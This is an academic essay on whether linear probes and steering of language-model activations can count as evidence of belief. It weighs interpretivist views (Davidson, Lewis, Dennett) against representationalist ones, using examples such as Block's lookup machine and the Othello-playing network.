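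The researchers then steered the model. It rarely retracted its answer when they steered it toward treating the answer as correct, and it retracted much more often when they steered it the other way. Steering toward "incorrect" made the model continue instead of stopping, adding information it could check the answer against, such as the birthplace of the person it had named. It also made the model attend more to the answer.

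This is better evidence of belief than a high score on capitals. In the uncle example, the probe's output followed the uncle's trades, not the market. The experiment also meets a condition that Levinstein and Herrmann take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it.

### All four tests together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four tests to a range of language models. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that draw a flat boundary, on the residual stream and on single attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another, and a large model has thousands of them.

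They also used controls, because a probe may learn a task by itself even if the model doesn't represent the property in question. A common control is to assign the labels at random and train the same kind of probe again. If the new probe still does well, the first probe's success on the real labels shows little about the model.

In large models, the probes were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along their directions reliably changed the models' later behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that held across subjects, as the toy example with affirmative and negated sentences would lead us to expect. Coherence was weaker. Mendozza and Søgaard call it moderate, based on how well the probes carried over from one dataset to another and on results from calibrated probes, where about 80 percent of the sentences that score 0.8 should be true. The results were most encouraging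 for single attention heads.

Some researchers conclude that AI models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists like Lewis hold that a state is a belief because of what it does.

This result is much better than the one from 2023, but it leaves two matters of judgment. Herrmann and Levinstein don't set a threshold for coherence, so someone has to decide whether a moderate amount is enough. And a reliable change in behavior counts in favor of belief only if it is the change the belief would cause.

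### Believing something and accepting it

Friedman and Duede argue that a state could pass all four tests without being a belief. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A caterer who believes that none of tonight's guests has a nut allergy may still plan the menu as if one of them did, because a mistake could kill someone. If asked to bet a dollar, the same caterer would bet that none of the guests has the allergy.

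What we accept depends on what is at stake, whereas what we believe should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. But acceptances, like beliefs, guide action, fit together more or less coherently, concern all kinds of subjects and are mostly true. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France", which a model would both believe and accept, can't learn from them to distinguish belief from acceptance.

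The four tests can't separate them either, because they measure a model's attitudes at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss adding a test of how beliefs should change as a model learns something new, but put it off until the techniques are better. Friedman and Duede think a researcher has to watch what a model does as the stakes and the evidence change.

They raise a related problem about fragmented minds. Someone may know that the bridge on the way to work is closed, and tell a neighbor so, but drive toward it the next morning. Some philosophers say that this person has different beliefs in different contexts. If models are like that, a probe that is accurate in the context where it was tested could reveal little about the model's beliefs in other contexts.

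Researchers can also mistake their own concepts for the model's. In the network trained on Othello games, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers looked for black and white pieces or for "mine" and "yours". A black piece is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. A researcher looking for truth could similarly miss that the model sorts sentences by whether experts accept them.

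Friedman and Duede support their view with a comparison from neuroscience. John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that their field was paying too much attention to circuits and not enough to behavior. They doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather alone. They thought it made more sense to start by watching birds fly, notice that they flap their wings, and then ask what feathers contribute.

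Their other example concerns fish that find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field around themselves. When two of these fish meet, each changes its signal to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists studied this response in detail by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They later watched the fish catch prey and realized that such broad signals mostly come from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

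The best reply is that researchers who work on internal states can vary the conditions too. To apply Friedman and Duede's own distinction, they could give a model the same information about the guests in a guessing game and while it plans the menu, and record a probe's score for "One of the guests has a nut allergy" each time. The probe is tracking belief if the score stays low while the model keeps nuts off the menu, and acceptance if the score rises when the model plans the menu. They could also steer the state in both settings, which they couldn't do with a caterer. Raising the score should change the model's guesses in the game if the state is a belief, but might change only the menu if it is an acceptance.

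The fish example supports this reply as much as it supports Friedman and Duede. The scientists discovered the filter by intervening on the animal, and they learned which signals to try by watching it hunt. Friedman and Duede do not deny that internal methods can produce important results, but they think these methods play a smaller role than behavior and that current probes are too crude to separate attitudes as similar as belief and acceptance. If the nut allergy experiment worked, it would answer their objection about probes, but it would also depend on their point about behavior, because it separates belief from acceptance only by varying the setting and the stakes.

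### Where the researcher interprets

The test for use depends on interpretation more than the other three do. Suppose researchers change a state so that a model loses a true belief. If the model wants to give correct answers, its answers should get worse. If it wants to deceive, it should get worse at deceiving, which could look quite different. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point themselves, and say that general tests for use aren't yet possible because nobody understands well enough how any large model decides what to write. Use is easier to test for grammar. If researchers change the state for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are" as the next word, whatever it wants.

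So a researcher who tests for use has to assume something about what the model wants, then ask whether the change in its behavior makes sense given that assumption and the belief. Karl's interpreter has the same task under Lewis's rationalization principle. The researcher also faces the difficulty Ramsey had with bets, since a surprising result may mean either that the state isn't a belief or that the model wants something else. Most experiments avoid this problem by asking the model to label sentences as true or false, so that the researchers can take for granted what it is trying to do.

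Other parts of the procedure have no counterpart in Davidson or Lewis. The usual interpreter applies charity to a person and never has to find a particular state in the person's head, let alone one that works the same way across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein apply something like charity to a candidate state and discard it if it does badly. If a state passes, they would use it to look for a model's systematic mistakes in areas where nobody has assumed that the model is right. Davidson's interpreter also looks for mistakes, but has to ask each time what would make most sense of the speaker. A probe computes every score by the same arithmetic, whether or not the result makes sense of the model.

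## Can an internal reading be independent evidence of belief?

An employer who doubts a model's account of its own hiring recommendations may look to a probe for independent evidence. Whether an interpretivist can accept it as such depends on what "independent" means. The probe's reading might be independent only in how researchers obtain it, since they can record a score without asking the model anything or watching it act. The calibration might also be independent, if researchers could find out how reliable the probe is without relying on behavior at any stage. The reading might also have independent authority, if it could be right about the model's beliefs even when everything the model does and would do counted against it.

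Davidson, Lewis and Dennett can all accept that researchers obtain readings independently. None of them allows researchers to calibrate those readings without using behavior, although Lewis comes close. Only Lewis leaves any room for a reading to outweigh a system's total behavior.

### Adding a probe to incomplete evidence

For an interpretivist, a system's total behavior decides what it believes, much as the votes decide who wins an election. An internal reading is like an exit poll, which can be a better guide to the winner than the first few districts to report but adds nothing once officials have counted every vote correctly.

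We can put this in terms of probability. Let *B* be the claim that a model has a certain belief, *D* its total behavior, *O* the part of *D* that anyone has observed, and *R* the result from a probe. *P*(*B* | *D*) is the probability of *B* given *D*. If *D* fixes *B*, this probability is either 1 or 0, and

*P*(*B* | *D*, *R*) = *P*(*B* | *D*).

Either all possible models with exactly this total behavior have the belief or none do, so selecting those with a high probe score does not change the proportion that have it. The equation describes an interpreter who has drawn every consequence of *D*. A real interpreter with a complete record might still be unsure what it implies, and a probe could help as a calculator helps someone who already has all the figures.

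Nobody has a complete record, though, and *P*(*B* | *O*, *R*) can be very different from *P*(*B* | *O*). Suppose a language model plans car trips, and we want to know whether it believes that a certain mountain pass is closed in January. We start with odds of 1 to 1. We then see the model send a January driver around by the valley road, which is twice as likely if it believes the pass is closed as if it doesn't. By Bayes's theorem, the odds that it has the belief are now 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 percent.

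Next we run the sentence "The pass is closed in January" through the model, and the probe gives it a high score. Suppose the probe gives a high score in 90 percent of cases where a model has the belief and in 10 percent of cases where it doesn't. The score is then nine times more likely if the model has the belief, so the odds rise from 2 to 1 to 18 to 1, or about 95 percent. A low score would have been nine times more likely without the belief, and would have lowered the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. So a reading can easily outweigh the behavior we happen to have seen.

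This calculation assumes that *O* and *R* are independent given *B*, meaning that once we know whether the model has the belief, we learn nothing more about the probe's score from its choice of road. That could easily be false. If we run the sentence in the same conversation, a mention of snow chains might lead the model to choose the valley road and also raise the score, whatever the model believes about the pass. In the worst case, the score is high exactly when the model chooses the valley road, so the reading adds nothing and the odds stay at 2 to 1. Running the sentence in a fresh conversation would reduce this risk.

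The probe's error rates may also change with the subject. If the rates for statements about roads are 60 and 40 percent instead of 90 and 10, a high score raises the odds only to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. Someone still using the old rates would be 95 percent confident in such cases and wrong in a quarter of them.

An interpretivist can accept all of this, because on their view the probe raises the probability of the belief by raising the probability of behavior that nobody has seen yet. If the model believes that the pass is closed, it should warn the next driver and avoid booking a hotel on the far side. Davidson had no objection to evidence of this sort, as long as nobody treated the link between the internal state and the belief as a strict law. In a reply to critics reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he denied that the lack of strict laws makes psychology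 less precise in practice than other sciences, and he assumed that meteorology and geology are far less precise than much of the research on perception.

### Predicting how a model will rate a story

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used probes to predict judgments that change as a model reads. They gave Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short machine-written stories. In one, a boy named Samuel falls down a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model to rate the story from 0 to 10 separately for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. The happiness rating fell when Samuel dropped into the hole and recovered when the creatures escaped. The researchers also collected ratings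 for genres and unrelated concepts.

They then ran the stories through the model again without a question and recorded its activations at layer 9. They trained linear probes on 2,500 stories to predict the ratings from these activations, and tested the probes on another 500. The typical error was 0.9 points on the ten-point scale for emotions and genres, and 1.1 points for the unrelated concepts. The model's ratings changed during nearly every story, so a probe that always predicted the average would probably have done worse.

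The researchers obtained these readings without asking the model about the story, but the probes still depended on its behavior. They were trained on the model's own ratings, and when their raw predictions were systematically too high or too low, Bigelow and colleagues corrected them by fitting a curve to those ratings. So such a probe predicts how the model would rate the story if asked. This could be very useful for following a model's view of a long document without interrupting it. But ratings are only one kind of behavior. If a model rated a story as very sad and then recommended it as cheerful bedtime reading, an interpreter would have to weigh both, but the probe has learned only from the ratings.

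The team also tried steering the model by adding a probe's direction to its activations. Doing this at one layer didn't change the ratings, because later layers undid the change. Steering at several neighboring layers did change them, and steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. A state can therefore be a good predictor even if changing it in one place has no effect, just as a barometer helps predict the weather even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Researchers need only the predictions to use the state as evidence of the belief, but they would need the steering results to argue that the state is part of the belief.

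### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Cappelen and Dever (2025) deny in *Going Whole Hog* that probes and similar tools can settle whether an AI system has beliefs and desires. Detecting an internal representation, they write, is "neither necessary nor sufficient for the presence of a genuine mental state". They argue that systems like ChatGPT do have beliefs and desires, and that we can find this out by observing what the systems do.

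Cappelen and Dever begin with a puzzle about how many ways a race between four people can end with exactly one tie, between two of them. Anthropic's language model Claude can work out that there are 36, because there are six pairs who could tie and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners. If Claude gives only the number, they think we could fail to find the missing steps among its activations even if it did reason its way to the answer.

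Cappelen and Dever's argument uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's idea that speakers follow complicated grammatical rules without being aware of them. In their example, part of a speaker's brain, the "Chomsky module", computes these rules, but the speaker usually talks by taking shortcuts, such as adapting remembered sentences. In idle moments the module checks sentences made with the shortcuts, and the brain changes any shortcut that breaks the rules. Someone who watched the brain during a conversation would find only the shortcuts, but Cappelen and Dever say the speaker is still following the rules. They add that the module could be outside the speaker's head, since a linguist or the whole community could do the correcting.

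To show that detection isn't sufficient, they describe researchers studying a network that identifies animals in pictures. The researchers find the image that most strongly activates a certain neuron, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognizes dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and something about the network, rather than the researchers' label, has to make it an image of a snout. Similarly, if neurons in a pattern shaped like Argentina fired whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

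The module example shows that researchers may miss something by looking in the wrong place or at the wrong time. But the example is about rules, and it is easier to accept that a community settles what counts as grammatical than that it settles whether a model believes a pass is closed.

A larger problem is that evidence for a belief doesn't have to be necessary or sufficient for it. The probe in the mountain pass example misses one belief in ten and gives a high score in one of every ten cases where there is no belief, so a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for the belief. It still raised the probability from 67 to 95 percent. Cappelen and Dever accept this standard when they discuss the steps that Claude writes out on request. They admit that those steps might have played no part in reaching the answer, but say that we need only good evidence, not conclusive evidence. The same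 standard should apply to activations.

The better point to take from the snout example is that we can't tell from activations alone what they represent. Cappelen and Dever allow that data from inside a model, combined with further philosophical argument, could support conclusions about content. The Othello experiment suggests what such an argument could look like, since altering the network's activation pattern changed its moves as if a piece had changed color.

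Behavior needs a linking argument too, because we need some reason to treat the words "The pass is closed" as the model's assertion and not just a string of tokens. Cappelen and Dever rely on assumptions about which mental capacities usually go together, for example that someone who answers complex questions correctly has usually reasoned about them. Someone who uses a probe has to defend a similar assumption, which in the mountain pass example is about the two error rates.

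### Where the error rates come from

To learn that a probe gives a high score in 90 percent of cases of belief, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model believes. Chalmers notes that training a probe requires the facts about the subject, which are easy to get for a game of Othello but much harder to get for realistic subjects. Even when researchers have these facts, they can treat them as a record of what the model believes only by applying a version of the principle of charity. If they question the model instead, they are interpreting its behavior.

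One statistical method comes closer to not needing settled cases. Suppose researchers record three signs of belief for many propositions: the model's answer to a direct question, its choice between two bets, and whether the probe's score is high or low. They find that the probe agrees with the answers 74 percent of the time and with the bets equally often, while the answers and the bets agree 68 percent of the time.

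Now assume that each sign is wrong equally often in both directions, and that the errors are independent. Two signs agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if one is right with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If each sign is right more than half the time, only one set of accuracies fits all three results. The probe must be right 90 percent of the time, and the answers and the bets 80 percent each. The probe then agrees with the answers, and also with the bets, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The answers and the bets agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

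The researchers have learned that the probe is a better guide than either kind of behavior, without settling what the model believed about any single proposition. So a probe can be more accurate than the signs researchers check it against, which removes one worry about calibration. But two of the three signs are behavior, and those two are the reason to think that all three reflect belief. If the researchers had used three probes and no behavior, they might have found the same pattern of agreement because all three probes responded to the word "not".

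Davidson thought that even complete knowledge of a system's insides would leave us in this position. *The Material Mind*, a 1973 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes scientists who understand the physics of the human body perfectly and build an artificial man named Art. Art is physically indistinguishable from a man and behaves like one. His makers can explain his every movement in terms of physics, much as researchers with a model's weights can calculate its every output. Davidson says that we think they have built Art correctly, psychologically, because he gives every appearance of thinking, acting and feeling like a man. Dennett would give a similar answer, because he counts an inner state as a representation only if it helps to regulate behavior.

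Lewis's interpreter can also start from the subject's history. If a model's training texts all give the same wrong date for a battle, researchers can check whether their probe gives that date a high score before the model has produced a word. None of the three philosophers comes closer than this to calibration without behavior. But researchers know that training on a text tends to produce a belief in what it says mainly because they have seen how trained models behave. On Lewis's account, the role of belief also includes its effects on action, so a probe that passed this test would still have to pass others.

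### Thermometers and touch

Even if researchers calibrate a probe against behavior, they can use it to correct judgments based on behavior in particular cases. People used thermometers to correct touch in the same way. They could tell hot from cold long before anyone made a thermometer, and nobody would have trusted the first ones if the liquid hadn't usually risen in things that felt hotter. But touch is often wrong. If you move one hand from ice water and the other from hot water into two bowls of equally lukewarm water, the bowl with the cold hand in it will seem warmer. If you swap hands, the other bowl will.

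It was reasonable to trust the thermometer over touch because judgments by touch had broken a rule that anything we call temperature has to obey. If one bowl is warmer than another, the second can't also be warmer than the first. Davidson mentions temperature, like length and weight, as a quantity we can measure only if such rules hold. Thermometer readings follow the rule much better than judgments by touch do. Thermometers also revealed simple laws, for example that mixing equal amounts of water at 20 and 40 degrees gives water at about 30.

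An interpreter might use a probe to correct a model's answers for similar reasons. Suppose that when asked whether the pass is open or closed in January, the model tends to choose whichever word comes first in the question. Its answers conflict, but the probe always gives "The pass is closed in January" a high score, and the model usually plans routes that avoid the pass. An interpretivist can trust the score and attribute the "open" answers to the wording, because this makes the best sense of the model's behavior as a whole.

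The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who had run experiments on decision making with Davidson, thought beliefs were no harder to study than many things in physics. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985), he saw little difference between inferring the structure of a person's beliefs and inferring the structure of radioactive decay. Nobody can observe either directly, and both take elaborate and subtle experiments.

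One of his examples is a theory of how children learn simple mathematical concepts, such as what an isosceles triangle is. According to the theory, a child guesses until they learn the concept and then answers correctly, with a fixed chance of learning it on each trial. Experimenters can't see the moment of learning, but they can estimate when it happens from the pattern of answers.

Suppose no child knows the concept at the start, a guess is right half the time, and the chance of learning on each trial is one in five. By the second trial, 20 percent of the children have learned the concept, and 60 percent will answer correctly. A child who answers correctly therefore has only a one in three chance of having learned it. If the experimenters had a good internal sign of learning, they could learn much more from it than from that single answer. They could test the sign by watching for later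 mistakes, which a child who has learned the concept shouldn't make.

Physicists eventually discovered that temperature has to do with the random motion of particles, which explains why thermometers work and why touch misleads us. Nobody now thinks that how hot something feels settles how hot it is, however many people touch it. Representationalists expect the science of belief to develop in the same way. For an interpretivist, having a belief is more like winning an election. Pollsters can improve their polls, and may even use them to show that a district has probably miscounted, but the winner is still the candidate with the most votes.

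### A reading that conflicts with everything else

The two comparisons give different results when a reading conflicts with total behavior. In the clinic example, the probe gives a high score to the claim that penicillin is safe for people allergic to it, but the model warns every allergic patient. Suppose it would do the same in every other relevant situation. Davidson would reject the score even if the probe had never been wrong before. He wrote that if "by absurdly remote chance" we came across a true generalization linking mental and physical events without exception, we would have no reason to believe it more than roughly true. Dennett would reject the score because it predicts the model's behavior worse than the obvious interpretation does.

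The equation *P*(*B* | *D*, *R*) = *P*(*B* | *D*) doesn't hold for Lewis if *D* is the total behavior of one individual, because an individual can have a belief by being in the state that plays that belief's role in others of its kind. A probe may be the best way to find out which state this individual is in, so Lewis could accept the reading as long as such readings rarely conflicted with behavior. He would still have to learn from behavior across the kind that the state was a belief.

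Representationalists reject the equation altogether, since they regard even total behavior as only evidence of belief. They can therefore let a probe overrule behavior, but they should rarely do so. Suppose that the model's conduct at the clinic makes it 1,000 times more likely that it knows the danger than that it thinks penicillin safe for these patients. If a probe for the second belief gives a high score in 90 percent of cases where the model has the belief and 10 percent of cases where it lacks it, a high score reduces the odds only to about 111 to 1. To make the two possibilities equally likely, the probe would have to give a mistaken high score in no more than about one in 1,000 of the cases where the model lacks the belief. Researchers would have to test about 3,000 such cases without a mistake to be 95 percent confident of this, and they would have to use behavior to establish that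 the model lacked the belief in those cases.

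## If two systems behave alike, can their insides make their beliefs differ?

To test whether a system's inner workings matter for belief, we can hold its total behavior fixed and vary only the workings. If two systems would behave identically in every situation, anyone who thinks total behavior determines belief has to say that they believe the same things. Several philosophers have tried to describe a pair for which this is hard to accept.

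### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considers every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. There are finitely many such strings because English has finitely many words. He imagines a team with unlimited time and money that picks out every conversation among them in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

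The team then loads the strings into a very simple machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence. When you answer, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types that string's fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine can hold a sensible conversation about anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of any good puns it makes.

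Block argues against the premise that the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks is enough for intelligence. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. The premise is harder to refute than older forms of behaviorism, because a paralyzed person, or a clever one who plays dumb, still has the capacity to reply sensibly without using it. It is also hard to imagine something without thoughts that perfectly imitates a thinker, but Block's machine is meant to be an example.

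The argument is about thought in general, but it extends to particular beliefs. Suppose the programmers use an advanced psychological theory to store exactly the replies that the real Aunt Bertha would give. She believes that Paris is in France. If the machine has no thoughts, it doesn't believe this, although it would type whatever she would in any conversation. Block argues that the same method could in principle control a robot. If the robot's eyes deliver pictures made up of black and white dots, there are only finitely many possible pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could store a suitable movement for each sequence. The time limit isn't essential to the argument, since programmers could prepare for any fixed length, and people can't talk forever either.

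Block's argument rules out only one way of producing behavior, and he does not require thinkers to work the way humans do. He imagines Martians whose films we enjoy and whose journals publish our papers. Psychologists then discover that the two species reason differently, much as one program might draw inferences directly from English sentences while another first translated them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent.

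### Replies to the lookup machine

An interpretivist could object that nobody could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences. The machine would then need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A smaller machine could store a single reply to each thing the other person might say, but if that person made 50 remarks, it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

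Block answers that the premise is a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely possible counterexample refutes it. This seems right, and it applies equally to claims about what belief is. But a language model's behavior can still be good evidence about its inner processing, as a representationalist would expect. Even a prompt of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. If a model replies sensibly to whatever we type, we can be sure it isn't looking up stored replies, because no computer could hold them all.

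Another reply is that interpreters may consider how a system produces its behavior. Dennett took this line in 1978 in comments on an early version of Block's paper. He was willing to say that sensible replies are enough for intelligence, provided the system produces them without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block objects that this gives up the original premise, because the new condition is about inner processing. He also thinks the condition is hard to state, because human beings may only postpone the explosion for long enough to get by. Requiring a thinker to avoid it altogether might therefore rule us out, but allowing postponement might let in some version of the machine.

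Block adds that a computer could simulate a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It would avoid a combinatorial explosion by solving the same equations over and over, but Block doubts that it would be thinking. This example is less persuasive than the lookup machine, because the simulation would have something corresponding to every state of the person's brain. Block admits that his argument about the simulation is incomplete.

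Byrne also allows the interpreter to learn about the subject's insides, if there are inner facts that would show it has no beliefs. An interpretivist can accept this condition and lose little in the dispute over probes, because the interpreter would use it to help decide whether a system has beliefs and could still use behavior to work out which ones. The model that warned allergic patients about penicillin wasn't looking up its replies, so this condition gives us no reason to believe the probe that contradicted it.

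Davidson could deny that Block's machine has thoughts without looking inside it, because he holds that thought requires a history of contact with the world, and the machine never encountered Paris or anything else. However, a robot that looked up its movements in a table could spend years among people, dogs and cities, so Davidson would need some further reason to deny that it has thoughts.

The remaining reply is that the machine does have beliefs. Dennett's *True Believers* seems to imply this, since we could predict the machine's remarks from the intentional stance as well as we could predict Aunt Bertha's. Block disagrees because he thinks the machine only repeats other people's intelligence. He describes a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to be a genius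 to anyone who doesn't know he is copying.

But Jones's total behavior would give him away, because he would be lost if one of the grandmasters left, whereas the lookup machine would talk just as well after all its programmers had died. Block also says that such a machine would be no more intelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. So his verdict rests on how simple the machine's processing is. He says it lacks the necessary "richness", and wishes he could say more about what that is. He points out that we can reject a definition of life on which paper clips are alive without having a better one. He is right, but this will persuade only those who find the machine as obviously thoughtless as a paper clip is lifeless. An interpretivist may suspect that we get this impression by picturing a tape recorder, although the machine would have vastly more parts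 than the universe has atoms.

### A body controlled from Mars

Byrne discusses a similar case that the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described in 1983. A human body has no brain, and a computer on Mars controls it. The computer has a vast list of what a typical human would do, given any history and any present stimulation, so the body behaves like a person in every situation. Peacocke concludes that the body has no propositional attitudes and is just "a Martian marionette".

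Byrne finds this verdict debatable. If the body lacks beliefs because thinking Martians are controlling it, an interpreter would already have to know that the Martians think, which is the kind of fact interpreters are supposed to work out. The interpreter might never finish working it out, because the Martians could be puppets of Venusians, who could be puppets of Plutonians. Byrne thinks we should leave the Martians out of the example. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the skull, our opinion about the body's mental life should stay the same. The result is a lookup machine in a human body, so the example gives us no reason to deny it beliefs beyond those we already had for Block's machine.

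### When two interpretations fit one system

Inner workings might also matter when a single system's behavior fits two interpretations. Davidson thought such cases were harmless, like using different temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, but a bucket of water that is below freezing on one scale is below freezing on the other. According to Curry, Davidson held that there is likewise a correct answer to whether someone has a certain belief, whatever method the interpreter uses.

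Davidson based this on what he called triangulation, in which two people compare their responses to something both can observe. They can do this only if they take themselves to share one world, and he thought this commits them to a single truth about what a third person believes. Dennett did allow for ties between conflicting interpretations but thought they were negligible in practice.

Some conflicts involve more than a choice of scale. Davidson's later method works out a speaker's degrees of belief from their preferences, using Jeffrey's rule. In the earlier example, a sentence had a value of 6 and its negation a value of −2, so the speaker's degree of belief in it was 0.25. Suppose the speaker is a farmer and the sentence is "It will rain tomorrow". We can produce a second interpretation by multiplying each outcome's probability by 1 plus a tenth of its value, and dividing its value by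 the same factor.

For rain the factor is 1.6, so the farmer's degree of belief becomes 0.4 and the value of rain becomes 3.75. For no rain the factor is 0.8, so the degree of belief becomes 0.6 and the value becomes −2.5. The probabilities still add up to 1, and Jeffrey's rule still holds, because 0.4 × 3.75 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 0. As long as no outcome is worth −10 or less on the original interpretation, both interpretations yield the same preferences.

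But the two interpretations differ on which of two events the farmer thinks more likely. Suppose the farmer believes to degree 0.3 that the next ball from an urn will be red, and doesn't care about the color. The value is then 0 and the factor is 1, so the second interpretation leaves the 0.3 unchanged. The farmer therefore thinks a red ball is more likely than rain on the first interpretation, but less likely on the second. By contrast, switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes which of two rooms is warmer. We can't decide between the interpretations by offering the farmer bets, because the second also changes how much a prize is worth to the farmer in wet and dry weather. Elliott notes that the basic conditions of Jeffrey's theorem don't single out one assignment of probabilities and values, though we can add conditions that do.

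Lewis's presumptions about what people can want and expect would help the interpreter choose between degrees of belief. If the farmer knows it rains on one day in four, 0.25 is the more reasonable degree of belief, and the interpreter should choose it. Lewis also thinks some contents are more eligible than others to be what someone believes or wants. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* dates this idea to the early 1980s, when Lewis began to favor interpretations that assign more natural properties to people's words.

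A standard example of an unnatural property is "grue". Something is grue if someone has examined it and it is green, or nobody has examined it and it is blue. So a person who expects unexamined emeralds to be grue expects them to be blue. An interpreter could make this expectation fit ordinary behavior toward emeralds by attributing strange enough desires to the person, but Lewis counts this against the interpretation. He also thinks we should not interpret people as having unnatural desires, such as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case wanting a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

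In a passage Elliott quotes, Lewis says that this constraint concerns the content and "not the thinker". A representationalist would rather learn more about the thinker. Suppose one state in the farmer's brain responded to evidence of rain and another to how badly the crops needed rain. By measuring the first state, researchers might be able to tell whether the farmer's degree of belief is 0.25 or 0.4. An interpretivist who used only behavior and rejected Lewis's presumptions would have to say that it is indeterminate.

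### Curry's relative beliefs

Curry argues that two interpreters can disagree about what someone believes and both be right. In the example of the doubting churchgoer, the priest and the deacon agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, but differ about which pattern of dispositions counts as believing in the resurrection. Curry calls such a pattern an interpreter's model of the belief, and holds that an attribution is true if the person fits the attributor's model well enough. The churchgoer believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model but not the deacon's, and she may or may not fit her own. If the deacon adopted the priest's model, he could truly say that she believes, even though she had not changed and he had not been mistaken before.

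Curry cites evidence that models of belief vary. For example, members of collectivist cultures are less likely than members of individualist cultures to attribute unusual beliefs to their compatriots. People also attribute beliefs for many purposes, such as predicting, judging and influencing one another, and Curry sees no reason why one model should serve them all best. Curry adds that even the best model for a purpose would not be the only true one. In Curry's comparison, a black bear that sees a ripe raspberry as a brighter red than we do is better at finding raspberries, but that doesn't mean we see the color wrongly.

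The same could happen with a language model that answers a question correctly but doesn't use that answer when making plans. One researcher might count the answer as enough for belief, while another might also require the plans to fit it. On Curry's view both could be right, and a probe trained on one researcher's judgments couldn't show whether the model has the belief by the other's standard. Curry separates the attitudes that people attribute in everyday life from the cognitive states that scientists study, so the probe could still be right about a cognitive state.

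The priest and the deacon may only be using a word differently, like two people who agree on a man's height but not on whether he is tall. Curry replies that people learn their models from one another and correct each other's, so most attributions don't conflict. That makes conflicts rarer, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are about the churchgoer rather than the word.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

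In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained their Othello network only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3 C4 F4 E3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that Othello has far too many possible positions for the network to have memorized them, so it wasn't a lookup machine.

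The team's probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong 1.7 percent of the time when they could draw curved borders between the classes, and much more often when they could draw only flat ones.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a probe with flat borders does work if it sorts discs into "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Editing the activations changed the network's moves, as it had in Li's experiment.

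A simplified case shows why the choice of categories matters. Suppose one activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if the two numbers match. Black discs therefore appear at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each color occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate black from white. A more flexible probe can multiply the two numbers, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white. But a simple probe can tell whether a disc is "mine" from the first number alone.

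We could describe the network as believing that the disc on e4 is black, or that it belongs to the player about to move. The legal moves are the same under both descriptions, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them, much as we convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. An interpretivist can therefore say that the researchers discovered how the network stores the position, not which of two beliefs it has.

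A representationalist can reply that the two beliefs are different in people. If you return to a game and forget which color you were playing, you may believe that the disc on e4 is black without believing that it is yours. Researchers could test for a similar difference in networks by changing only the state that records whose turn it is. A network that used stored colors to choose its moves would start playing for the other side, while one that used "mine" and "yours" would keep choosing the same moves. So two networks could respond identically to every list of moves and still respond differently to this intervention.

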